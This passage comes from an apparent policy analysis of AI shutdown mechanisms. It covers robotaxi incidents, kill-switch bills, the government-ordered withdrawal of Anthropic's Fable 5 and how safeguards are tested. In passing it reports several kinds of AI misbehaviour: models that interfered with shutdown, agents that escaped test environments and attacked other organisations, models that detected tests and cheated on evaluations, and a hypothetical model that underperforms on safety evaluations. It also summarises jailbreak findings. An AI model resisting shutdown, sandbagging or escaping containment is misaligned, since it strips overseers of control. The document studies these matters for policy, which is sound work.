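The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) found that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Koopman goes further and considers it beyond doubt that the dragging made the injuries much worse. The commissioned reports were partly redacted, and Cruise had reason to want a favourable account.

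Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. The update corrected the car's response to this type of crash, but software that chooses between moving and staying put can still misjudge other types.

Stopping the rest of the fleet took much longer. Cruise kept its other driverless cars on the road after the crash, although more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time the company briefed regulators the next day. The California DMV found that Cruise showed it a video ending at the taxi's first stop and did not mention the later movement. The department learned of that movement from another agency, received the full video on 13 October and ordered Cruise's commercial service off California's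 roads on 24 October. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later.

Detection by the regulator and decision-making took up almost all of those 22 days before the order, and execution took very little. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, later announced a settlement over incomplete crash reports, two of which left out the dragging. An authority that can order a shutdown needs its own access to the evidence, because the operator may be slow to supply the facts that would justify one.

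### The San Francisco blackout

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to move quickly out of the way because the public had criticised robotaxis for blocking traffic. Waymo, a rival robotaxi company, showed the opposite risk on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases they also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for an answer. Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator that this worked without notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions.

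Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company recorded as needing outside help, totaling at least 53 hours. Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that the cars resumed driving themselves after more than 96% of them.

The remaining stops mattered more than one would expect from that percentage. According to a hearing summary by the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The summary also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

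The cars stopped without anyone pressing a stop button, because their rule for uncertain situations was to stand still until a person answered. That is safe for a single car but harmful to a city when many cars do it. A blackout triggers hundreds of help requests at once, so the remote staff became a shared point of failure.

Suppose 20 remote staff can each answer two requests a minute, and 50 requests arrive each minute. The staff can answer only 40, so the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes about seven and a half minutes to reach the front. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote staff it has for each car, so outsiders can't calculate how close its service is to having requests arrive faster than staff can answer them.

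Waymo says it suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m., almost an hour after the surge began. That stopped new trips but left cars on the road. Smart Cities Dive quotes the company as saying it had them pull over and park, then returned them to depots "in waves". Returning them all at once could have sent hundreds of cars through dark junctions.

The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, which should help it detect a blackout sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need less help. Both changes are sensible, though only another large blackout would show how well they work. An operator could also limit how long a car waits for an answer and have it park somewhere clear when the limit expires. As the Cruise crash showed, the car should do this only if it has not hit anything.

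### Emergency geofencing orders

California's AB 1777, a 2024 law whose requirements for driverless cars took effect in July 2026, lets emergency officials send a driverless-car company a message with a geofence, a boundary drawn on a digital map to identify an area. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

This is a partial shutdown, because the cars keep working everywhere else. The official has already detected the problem and decided what to do, so the deadline mainly applies to carrying out that decision. The blackout makes a fixed deadline look useful. At the hearing, San Francisco officials complained that Waymo had once taken almost an hour to respond to city staff. The SFCTA reports that city officials expect the company to follow geofences at emergency scenes.

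The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so a car stuck in traffic may take longer to leave. Leaving may also be the wrong response. After the Cruise crash, emergency workers asked the remote staff to keep the taxi where it was while they freed the pedestrian. A geofencing system should therefore let officials hold a particular car in place while sending the others away.

Geofencing suits a fire on one street better than a blackout across a third of the city. An order to leave such a large area would send hundreds of cars through the junctions that were causing the trouble. Parking most of the cars first would probably be safer.

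### Copies that the operator can't reach

A company can close its own gateway, but the model may also run elsewhere. The Indian Express (2026) notes that AI systems can run in many data centres around the world, with backup systems that preserve work during an outage. Those backups can undermine a shutdown, because software that restarts failed services may also restart a model that was stopped deliberately. The shutdown procedure therefore has to disable automatic recovery too.

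Copies on customers' own equipment are harder to shut down. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, a security company, told ITPro that AI is already on phones, laptops and company networks, and that "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." An up-to-date register of authorised copies would help the provider find them. For copies on a partner's servers, the provider can supply the weights in encrypted form and require a key that expires regularly. It can then stop a copy from being used by not renewing the key, provided the partner can't save an unencrypted copy.

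No shutdown control works reliably on open weights, which anyone can download. A user can remove a built-in expiry date or run the model offline. Some experts have suggested building shutdown controls into chips, but The Indian Express reports that this could take years. It would also leave existing chips unchanged.

Other people can still limit what a downloaded model does. A cloud company can suspend the account running it, and a bank can revoke the credentials that an agent has stolen. These measures depend on someone identifying the agent, and they don't delete the downloaded weights. The developer can therefore prevent misuse most effectively before release.

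Websites might also try to stop a hostile agent by showing it text that makes it halt. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested this in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* with a benchmark called KILLBENCH. The best method stopped an average of 47% of attempts that the agent had not already refused, and 98% in one set-up. Every method also disrupted harmless agents.

### Services that depend on the model

Stopping a model can interrupt work at thousands of organisations that have done nothing wrong, and Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that this could happen "overnight". Smaller companies may suffer most if they rely on a single model and can't afford alternatives.

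The usual remedy is a fallback, which may be another model, simpler software or a manual process. An organisation first has to list where it uses AI, which provider each use depends on, and what data and systems are connected to each use. It can then decide which work has to continue. A hospital might keep a manual process for prescriptions but let its automatic meeting summaries stop.

A fallback model needs to be independent of whatever caused the shutdown. An older version from the same provider won't help if the provider has stopped all inference. A model from another company avoids that problem but may have the same dangerous fault, since different companies' models often make the same mistakes. For critical work, a manual process or a simple, narrow program may be a better fallback than a second language model. This advice comes mostly from vendors and from reasoning about common causes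 of failure, since there is little published evidence on how well fallbacks work in real AI shutdowns.

A staged stop gives dependent services time to switch to alternatives. The operator might block dangerous capabilities immediately, stop accepting new jobs a few minutes later and end read-only uses last. The delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the model can do in the meantime.

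Suppose a faulty agent can make 10 wrong payments a minute, each of up to €200, and a sudden stop would cost a warehouse €20,000 in spoiled orders. Five minutes' notice allows up to €10,000 of wrong payments, so it is worth giving if it saves the orders. Fifteen minutes' notice isn't worth giving, because it could allow €30,000 of wrong payments, more than the spoiled orders would cost. If the possible harm is a death or an attack on another company, the dangerous activity should stop without notice, even if the rest of the service stops in stages.

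### A switch that attackers could seize

A control that can stop every customer's service is an attractive target because an attacker who seized it could cause a widespread outage or demand a ransom. The Indian Express reports similar concerns about earlier kill switches in smartphones and web infrastructure. An attacker might also disable the control before misusing the model.

Splitting authority among several people reduces the risk that someone seizes it but can slow a legitimate stop. Suppose each authorised person has an 80% chance of being reachable within five minutes, and an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any one person's key. If these chances are independent, the results are as follows.

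| Keys needed to stop the system | Staff can stop it within five minutes | Attacker can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 80% | 1% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 4.9% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.001% |

Requiring any two of five people to order a stop is better on both counts than relying on one. An attacker would have to make four of the five unavailable to prevent a stop. These figures do not hold if all five keys work through the same identity system.

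Larger stops should also require more keys. One engineer on duty should be able to end a session or suspend an account, since a mistake affects few people and is easy to reverse. Stopping all inference could require two people. A renewable control needs similar protection, because an attacker who shuts down the renewal service can stop everything without any keys.

In some tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the shutdown control should not depend on the model's cooperation, and agents should not have access to its keys. A model that helps run the company's servers should also not be able to reopen the gateway after a shutdown. The people who reopen it should first confirm that the fault that caused the shutdown is gone.

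## Who may order a shutdown

A company with a working shutdown control may refuse to use it or wait too long, as Cruise did after the San Francisco collision. Lawmakers can require a company to be able to stop its system, but that duty alone leaves the decision with the company. Lawmakers can also give an official the power to order a stop. Without the duty, however, the company may be able to obey the order only by stopping far more than the official asked for, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

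| Measure | Duty to be able to stop | Official power to order a stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Yes | No | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | In force since January 2026 |
| US export-control letter to Anthropic | No | Yes, through licensing | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US Congress) | Yes | Yes | Introduced in July 2026, not law |
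| California's Executive Order N-9-26 | No | No | Signed in September 2026; led to the recommendations below |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Yes | Yes | Not law |

### The 2024 veto

The California Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill did not give any official an emergency power to order a shutdown.

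Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* quotes him calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public". In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and training cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in a risky setting. The duty would have applied to a large model answering customers' questions but not to a small one running a power station.

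Newsom then set up an expert group, which reported in June 2025. TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* noted that the report kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53, which Newsom signed later in 2025, as a compromise that favored transparency over regulatory control. The first government order to withdraw a leading AI model therefore came from Washington, under an export law.

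### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that blocked risky security requests. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to either model, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff.

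Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic could switch off a model within hours, but separating the users named in the order from the rest would have required identity checks on a very large number of people.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had got past Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the government and the company disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had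 refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic regarded the findings as minor.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later tested eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and competitors' products, and reported that all could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, the order took away very little that an attacker could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

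The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without public consultation. Rozenshtein describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied to every foreign national. Under existing rules, giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology can count as an export, but a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights or source code. A customer sued on 23 June, arguing that access was not an export.

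Users lost the two models for up to 18 days. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, objected that the order came without warning or a transition period and hurt the people who defend computer systems against attack. The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Fable returned with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's measurements, blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement still inconvenienced some users after the shutdown ended. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that Anthropic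 was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could have created uncertainty about the sale. The power to order a shutdown can therefore influence a company even when no shutdown is in effect.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office gives two reasons for the bill: the break-in at Hugging Face and the "awkward" use of an export law against Fable. It also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. Voters who support that requirement might feel differently about giving a particular official the power to order a shutdown.

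The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates. The bill would not cover a laboratory that kept a dangerous model entirely to itself, or the small model in Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

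A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The bill does not define shutting the system down or explain how that differs from stopping inference. Unlike SB 1047, it does not mention halting a training run.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through the department's cybersecurity agency, but would only have to "consider" requiring a graduated framework. The framework could include slowing the system or reducing its computing power, disabling a capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. If the Secretary considered the framework and rejected it, companies would have to build the means for a full stop but not for a slowdown. Lieu's office describes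 the bill more strongly, listing the ability to slow a system among its requirements and saying that it establishes a graduated response.

The emergency power begins when the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with it
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
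- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The loss-of-control category has no minimum level of harm, so read literally, it might include a coding agent that deletes branches its user wanted to keep. The main protection against an excessive response is that the ordered action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

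The bill might not have applied to either event that its sponsors cite. It covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. The government could argue that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the models had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the attack still fell under that exception. Legislators could settle this by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

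The Fable order was based on what attackers might do with the model, but the bill requires an incident to have already happened. A user getting past a safeguard without causing harm does not clearly fit any of the bill's four kinds of incident. If Congress wants officials to be able to act before harm occurs, it needs to add that power to the bill, along with a standard of evidence.

| Step | Time allowed by the bill |
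|---|---|
| Secretary issues the rule on shutdown capability | 90 days after enactment, then yearly |
| Secretary publishes voluntary shutdown standards | 180 days after enactment |
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| Company carries out an order | No fixed limit |
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary decides | 5 days after the request; silence counts as refusal |
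| Company asks a federal appeals court for review | 60 days after the order |
| Order expires | No date |

Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order. That is sensible in an emergency, since an appeal could otherwise keep a dangerous system running. But a mistaken order could last a week before the Secretary had to answer, and longer if the company then had to go to court.

The company must preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site, and report to Congress on the incident and the actions ordered. These duties would leave a much better record than the Fable withdrawal did.

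Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company exactly at the bill's revenue threshold, 25 days of defiance could cost a full year of the revenue counted toward that threshold. A company that corrects a trivial or technical breach within 30 days of discovering it pays no penalty.

Much of the bill's effect would depend on the Secretary's rules, which would update the coverage of companies and systems and determine whether graduated measures are compulsory. The bill sets no maximum time for a shutdown and does not require a company to demonstrate one in advance. The binding rule would be due 90 days before the voluntary standards on how to shut a system down.

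### California's second attempt

By September 2026 Newsom had changed his position, which CalMatters attributes to public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. On 18 September he signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave state agencies until 16 November to advise on changes to the law but did not itself create a shutdown power. The possible changes include a "kill switch" for the most advanced models that independent bodies would check continually. The order also raised the question of whether companies should have to report loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones.

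According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends requiring developers of large systems to demonstrate that they could shut their models down. It also recommends letting the state order a stop when a company refuses to contain a system. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the developer would have to act first, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not deal with a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack. A complete shutdown would be the last resort, and an order would stay in force while a court considered a challenge.

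The report treats shutdown as a set of procedures that a company prepares with its cloud providers, including halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent testers would check regularly that a model could not resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. This is stricter than the federal bill, which would let a company claim the ability to shut a model down without ever having used it. The report acknowledges that models already running on outside servers are hard to disable.

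The rule that the company acts first could delay a shutdown order for too long. A company in Knight Capital's position, trying to repair a faulty system while it ran, could honestly tell the state that it was dealing with the problem. A statute should therefore limit how long an attempted repair can delay an order, perhaps to minutes for an active attack and to a longer period for a fault that does damage slowly.

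The proposed reporting deadlines suit an emergency power much better than the current deadline does. The report proposes shortening SB 53's 15-day limit to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe were imminent. Under the token bucket limit described earlier, which allows 50 actions at once and 10 more each minute, an agent could take 216,050 actions in 15 days and 28,850 in 48 hours. Even 24 hours is too long for an attack in progress, so the state would also need reports from victims and outside researchers.

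California legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026, so they had not acted on the report at the start of that month. Any resulting bill will probably go to Governor Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who intends to work with the legislature on one, according to Al Bayan. Newsom has also recommended a power to cap the use of AI to design successor systems, which could make a bill harder to pass.

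### Three cases

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The two proposals lead to quite different answers in the hypothetical cases below.

**An agent attacks a hospital.** Suppose an agent given a routine job starts locking a hospital's patient records. Under the federal bill this is a loss-of-control scenario, so the Secretary could act before anyone died. That power is less certain if a criminal told the agent to attack, because the agent is pursuing the criminal's goal and the bill does not define "operator" clearly enough to show whether the criminal counts as one. The attack might then qualify only after 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. California's trigger avoids this problem because it depends on the danger to patients,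 regardless of the agent's instructions. The state would still have to give the company a chance to act. In either case the proportionate order is to suspend the attacker's account and agents without interrupting other customers' work.

**A model hides a capability.** Suppose a model can write working cyberattacks but performs badly whenever it detects a safety evaluation. Under the federal bill, hiding a capability from a monitoring mechanism is a covered incident even if it causes no harm. But the bill excludes structured testing, where this hiding takes place, so the Secretary would need evidence that the model had also deceived the monitoring of its ordinary use. California's emergency power would probably not apply, because a hidden capability does not by itself endanger anyone. These limits on shutdown orders seem right. It is better to restrict the model while independent testers investigate,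 particularly since poor results may just mean that the model lacks the ability.

Suppose a model that checks prescriptions at 400 hospitals begins to cause a total of two dangerous errors a day, and the developer needs five days to repair it. Leaving it on during the repair would cause 10 errors. Stopping it abruptly would be worse if it caused 15 errors while staff returned to manual checks. If a day's notice let every hospital prepare, the only errors would be the two made during that day.

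The federal bill handles this last case poorly. It requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but not when issuing an order. The order must be proportionate to the incident, but the Secretary need not weigh the harm of stopping the system against the harm of letting it run. Congress could correct this with one sentence requiring that comparison and, where time allows, a transition to a backup. California's rule that full shutdown comes last also favors less drastic measures, but a statute would still need to name harm to those who depend on the system as a reason for choosing one.

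### Political misuse

An official who can switch off a company's main product can use the threat to punish or control the company. Critics had some reason to suspect that the Fable order served this purpose. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Rozenshtein writes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This does not prove a political motive, and Sacks presented the order as a reluctant last resort.

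Supporters of a statute can reply that the government has already shown it will act without one. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the administration, which only ten days earlier had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by outsiders.

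A new statute would reduce the danger only if it restrained the official, and the AI Kill Switch Act does too little of that. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but all three serve the same president. The first appeal goes to the person who gave the order. Non-public information that companies submit is exempt from freedom-of-information requests under the bill, which protects trade secrets but could hide weak evidence. The bill also doesn't clearly stop an administration from using export law again.

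The most useful addition would be an expiry date on shutdown orders. An order could lapse after, say, seven days unless a court extended it, much as permission lapses under a renewable control. The government could still act immediately, but it would have to show its evidence to someone independent within that time. The court would need technical advice and a way to examine secret material.

### Mistakes under time pressure

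Officials will sometimes have to decide before they know whether a report is true. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* is the harm a stop would then prevent and *C* is the cost of stopping. A stop is worthwhile on average when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *H*

If a shutdown would cost users $50 million and prevent $1 billion of harm from a reported danger, it is justified whenever the danger is more than 5% likely to be real. When the likelihood is just above 5%, about 19 in 20 shutdown orders would turn out to have been unnecessary. A well-run system would therefore make many visible mistakes that look foolish afterwards.

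Narrower measures make those mistakes much cheaper. If disabling one capability prevents the same harm at a cost of $5 million, officials need only a 0.5% probability of that harm to justify it. This is the best argument for making the graduated framework compulsory. Quick reversal also lowers the cost. If the cost is proportional to time, an 18-day mistake costs nine times as much as a two-day one.

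Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a common scale for techniques that defeat a model's safeguards. It would score how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how little effort it takes and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low for gain because weaker models could do the same. Officials could use such a scale to set a threshold for orders, but someone independent should set the scores, since the companies drafting the scale sell AI models or the cloud services that run them.

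### State and federal authority

Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have an opportunity and perhaps a moral duty to protect their citizens. California has a practical advantage because many of the largest AI companies are based there. But ordering a Californian company to stop a model could also cut off users in every other state, and possibly federal agencies. Two governments might also give opposite orders.

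Limiting a state's order to users inside the state would reduce the conflict. A location block could roughly do this, but it would not contain an agent that attacks targets elsewhere. A better arrangement might let a state act first by issuing a temporary order, which the federal government could confirm or cancel before it expires. This depends on a federal authority being willing to examine the case.

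Some proposals in Congress would give the federal government much more power. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a draft of a separate bill that would let the federal government freeze and override a state's lawsuit against an AI company by filing its own. States that joined the federal system could help with enforcement in emergencies. For now, California can still sue. Its Attorney General sued OpenAI in the week of the November recommendations over cyberattacks by the company's agents. A lawsuit can win damages or change a company's conduct, but it is usually far too slow to stop an attack.

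### Free speech

Because a chatbot's answers are information, an order that cuts off access to them may interfere with the right to receive information. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that American export rules exempt widely published software, that a sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and that both exemptions reflect constitutional protection for speech. The customer who sued over Fable raised the exemption for informational materials.

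The objection is strongest when an official orders a stop because of what a model tells people. It is much weaker when the model is breaking into a hospital's computers, since the order is then aimed at conduct. A statute would be easier to defend if it listed harmful actions as triggers and required the narrowest effective stop. The federal bill's reference to any unintended goal is too broad, because it could arguably cover a chatbot that criticised the government against its developer's wishes. The bill should state that lawful expression alone is never a covered incident.

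### Harm to people who depend on the system

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported worries that ordered shutdowns would interrupt businesses that rely on the models. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) presents the most extreme version of the objection, opening with an imagined AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed its servers' passwords to lock out its human controllers.

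In that situation an order would achieve nothing unless the company had a shutdown control that the AI could not access. This is a good reason to require proof of the control beforehand, as California's report does. Services that depend on a model would not be safe without the control either, because a company can withdraw the model for its own reasons. Fable's users lost access to the model when there was no kill-switch law.

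Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, says "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" and argues that customers will prefer developers who can stop their agents. If he is right, many companies will build shutdown controls without a law, and the legal requirement will matter mainly for those that don't. But customers can't tell whether the controls work, and they bear much of the harm from a sudden shutdown. A law could require providers of widely used models to give critical customers a tested transition plan. It could also require an official who orders a shutdown to follow that plan unless the delay would endanger more people than the shutdown.

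## Testing safeguards and keeping them in working order

California's November report would require companies to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. A demonstration shows only that the control worked on that day. Afterwards, engineers move servers, passwords expire, and a software update can disable a filter without anyone noticing. A regulator therefore needs evidence of how often a safeguard fails in normal use and how long a failure could go undetected.

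### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question set | Error rates on known cases, comparable between products and over time | Errors on cases that nobody put in the set |
| Timed attempts by experts | How much skilled effort it takes to get past the safeguard | How often real users get past it |
| Shutdown drill | Whether the stop works and how long it takes | Whether staff would notice a real fault |
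| Records of real use | What users and agents actually do | Misses that nobody noticed |

A fixed question set is the least expensive of these tests and the easiest to repeat after each software update. But its questions stay the same no matter how the safeguard responds, whereas an attacker would rephrase them. Experts who try to get past a safeguard behave much more like attackers, but their results are measured in hours of work or dollars spent, which can't be converted into a miss rate.

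A shutdown drill that staff know is coming measures only how long they take to carry out the shutdown. To also measure how long they take to detect a problem and decide to act, a manager could release a harmless test agent that exceeds its permissions, without warning the people on duty. Drills are better for finding faults than for estimating how often a control fails, since a control that fails 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing ten drills in a row.

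Records of real use are the only direct evidence about actual harm, but harmful requests that a filter missed are hard to find in them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the filter misses 10% of the harmful ones. About one in 10,000 of the requests it lets through is then harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 300,000 of them to find 30 misses. A second filter can pick out suspicious requests for the reviewer, but the resulting estimate leaves out harmful requests that neither filter recognizes.

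### What 300 questions can show

China's standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more forbidden questions. A model that refuses 285 out of 300 just passes, but its true refusal rate, over all the questions that testers might have drawn, could be from about 92% to 97% (the 95% interval). It could therefore answer about 3% of forbidden questions or about 8%, more than twice as many.

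Luck matters most for models close to the pass mark.

| True share refused | Chance of passing with 300 questions |
|---|---|
| 92% | 3% |
| 93% | 10% |
| 94% | 28% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 97% | 98% |

If a provider could take the test five times with fresh questions and submit the best result, a model that truly refuses 93% of the requests it should refuse would pass about 42% of the time. A regulator should therefore count every attempt. To be 95% confident that the model's true refusal rate is at least 95%, the regulator would have to require at least 292 refusals out of 300.

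A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a simple rule:

highest error rate compatible with no errors ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A filter that stops all 300 harmful test requests could still miss up to 1% of harmful requests once deployed. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmful test requests without a miss.

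These figures assume that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. A tester may write 30 questions and produce ten variants of each. If the correlation between results for variants of the same question is 0.5, the 300 questions carry about as much information as 55 independent ones (300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55). A score of 95% would then be compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 98%. A test report should give the number of original questions as well as the total.

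### Training to the test

A published pass mark gives providers a reason to improve their scores without improving the safeguard. Suppose a keyword filter catches 80% of harmful requests. The provider tests it on a bank of 500 such requests and adds a phrase from each of the 100 it missed to the filter's list. The filter now catches 100% of the requests in the bank, but perhaps 81% of other harmful requests. This can happen without any cheating, because a conscientious engineer would also fix the failures found in a test.

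A regulator can keep some test questions secret, replace them after use, and compare scores on the secret and public sets. If each set has 300 questions and the public score is 95%, a score more than about four points lower on the secret set is unlikely to be due to chance. Writing new questions takes skilled people, so the regulator needs a budget for it every year.

Models can also distort a test without their developers' help. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models were increasingly distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has encountered both problems. In April 2026 it described an agent in a sealed test environment that worked out the institute's name, despite measures to hide it. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of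 their cyberattack capabilities.

Those tests measured models' abilities, but a learned safeguard built on a similar model might also behave differently when tested. Non-learned controls, such as keyword lists and rate limits, have the advantage that they can't detect a test, but their operators can still tighten the settings for an inspection and loosen them afterwards. An inspector should therefore test the live service from an ordinary account, without notice.

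### How long safeguards hold out against experts

The best public evidence on deliberate attacks comes from AISI, whose experts try to get past safeguards and record how long it takes. They look for a "universal jailbreak", one technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests to a given model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says they found one for every system they tested. Answers obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

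The effort they needed varied enormously.

| System and subject | Expert time |
|---|---|
| A leading system, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another leading system released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The roughly fortyfold difference between the two systems in the biological tests came after several companies added more layers of safeguards. It is partly due to what attackers already knew, because the ten-minute attack used a publicly known weakness and the seven-hour attack required the experts to develop something new. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the 2026 GPT-5.5 result. After that result, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

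Safeguards protect much better against some kinds of misuse than others. Xander Davies of AISI puts the time needed to jailbreak a model at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). A company that publishes only its biology figure would therefore overstate how well the whole product is protected. Davies also says open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded.

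More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of differences in resistance. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into building and testing their defences. This is a fairly strong argument for a mandate, since it suggests that companies choose to leave some systems poorly protected.

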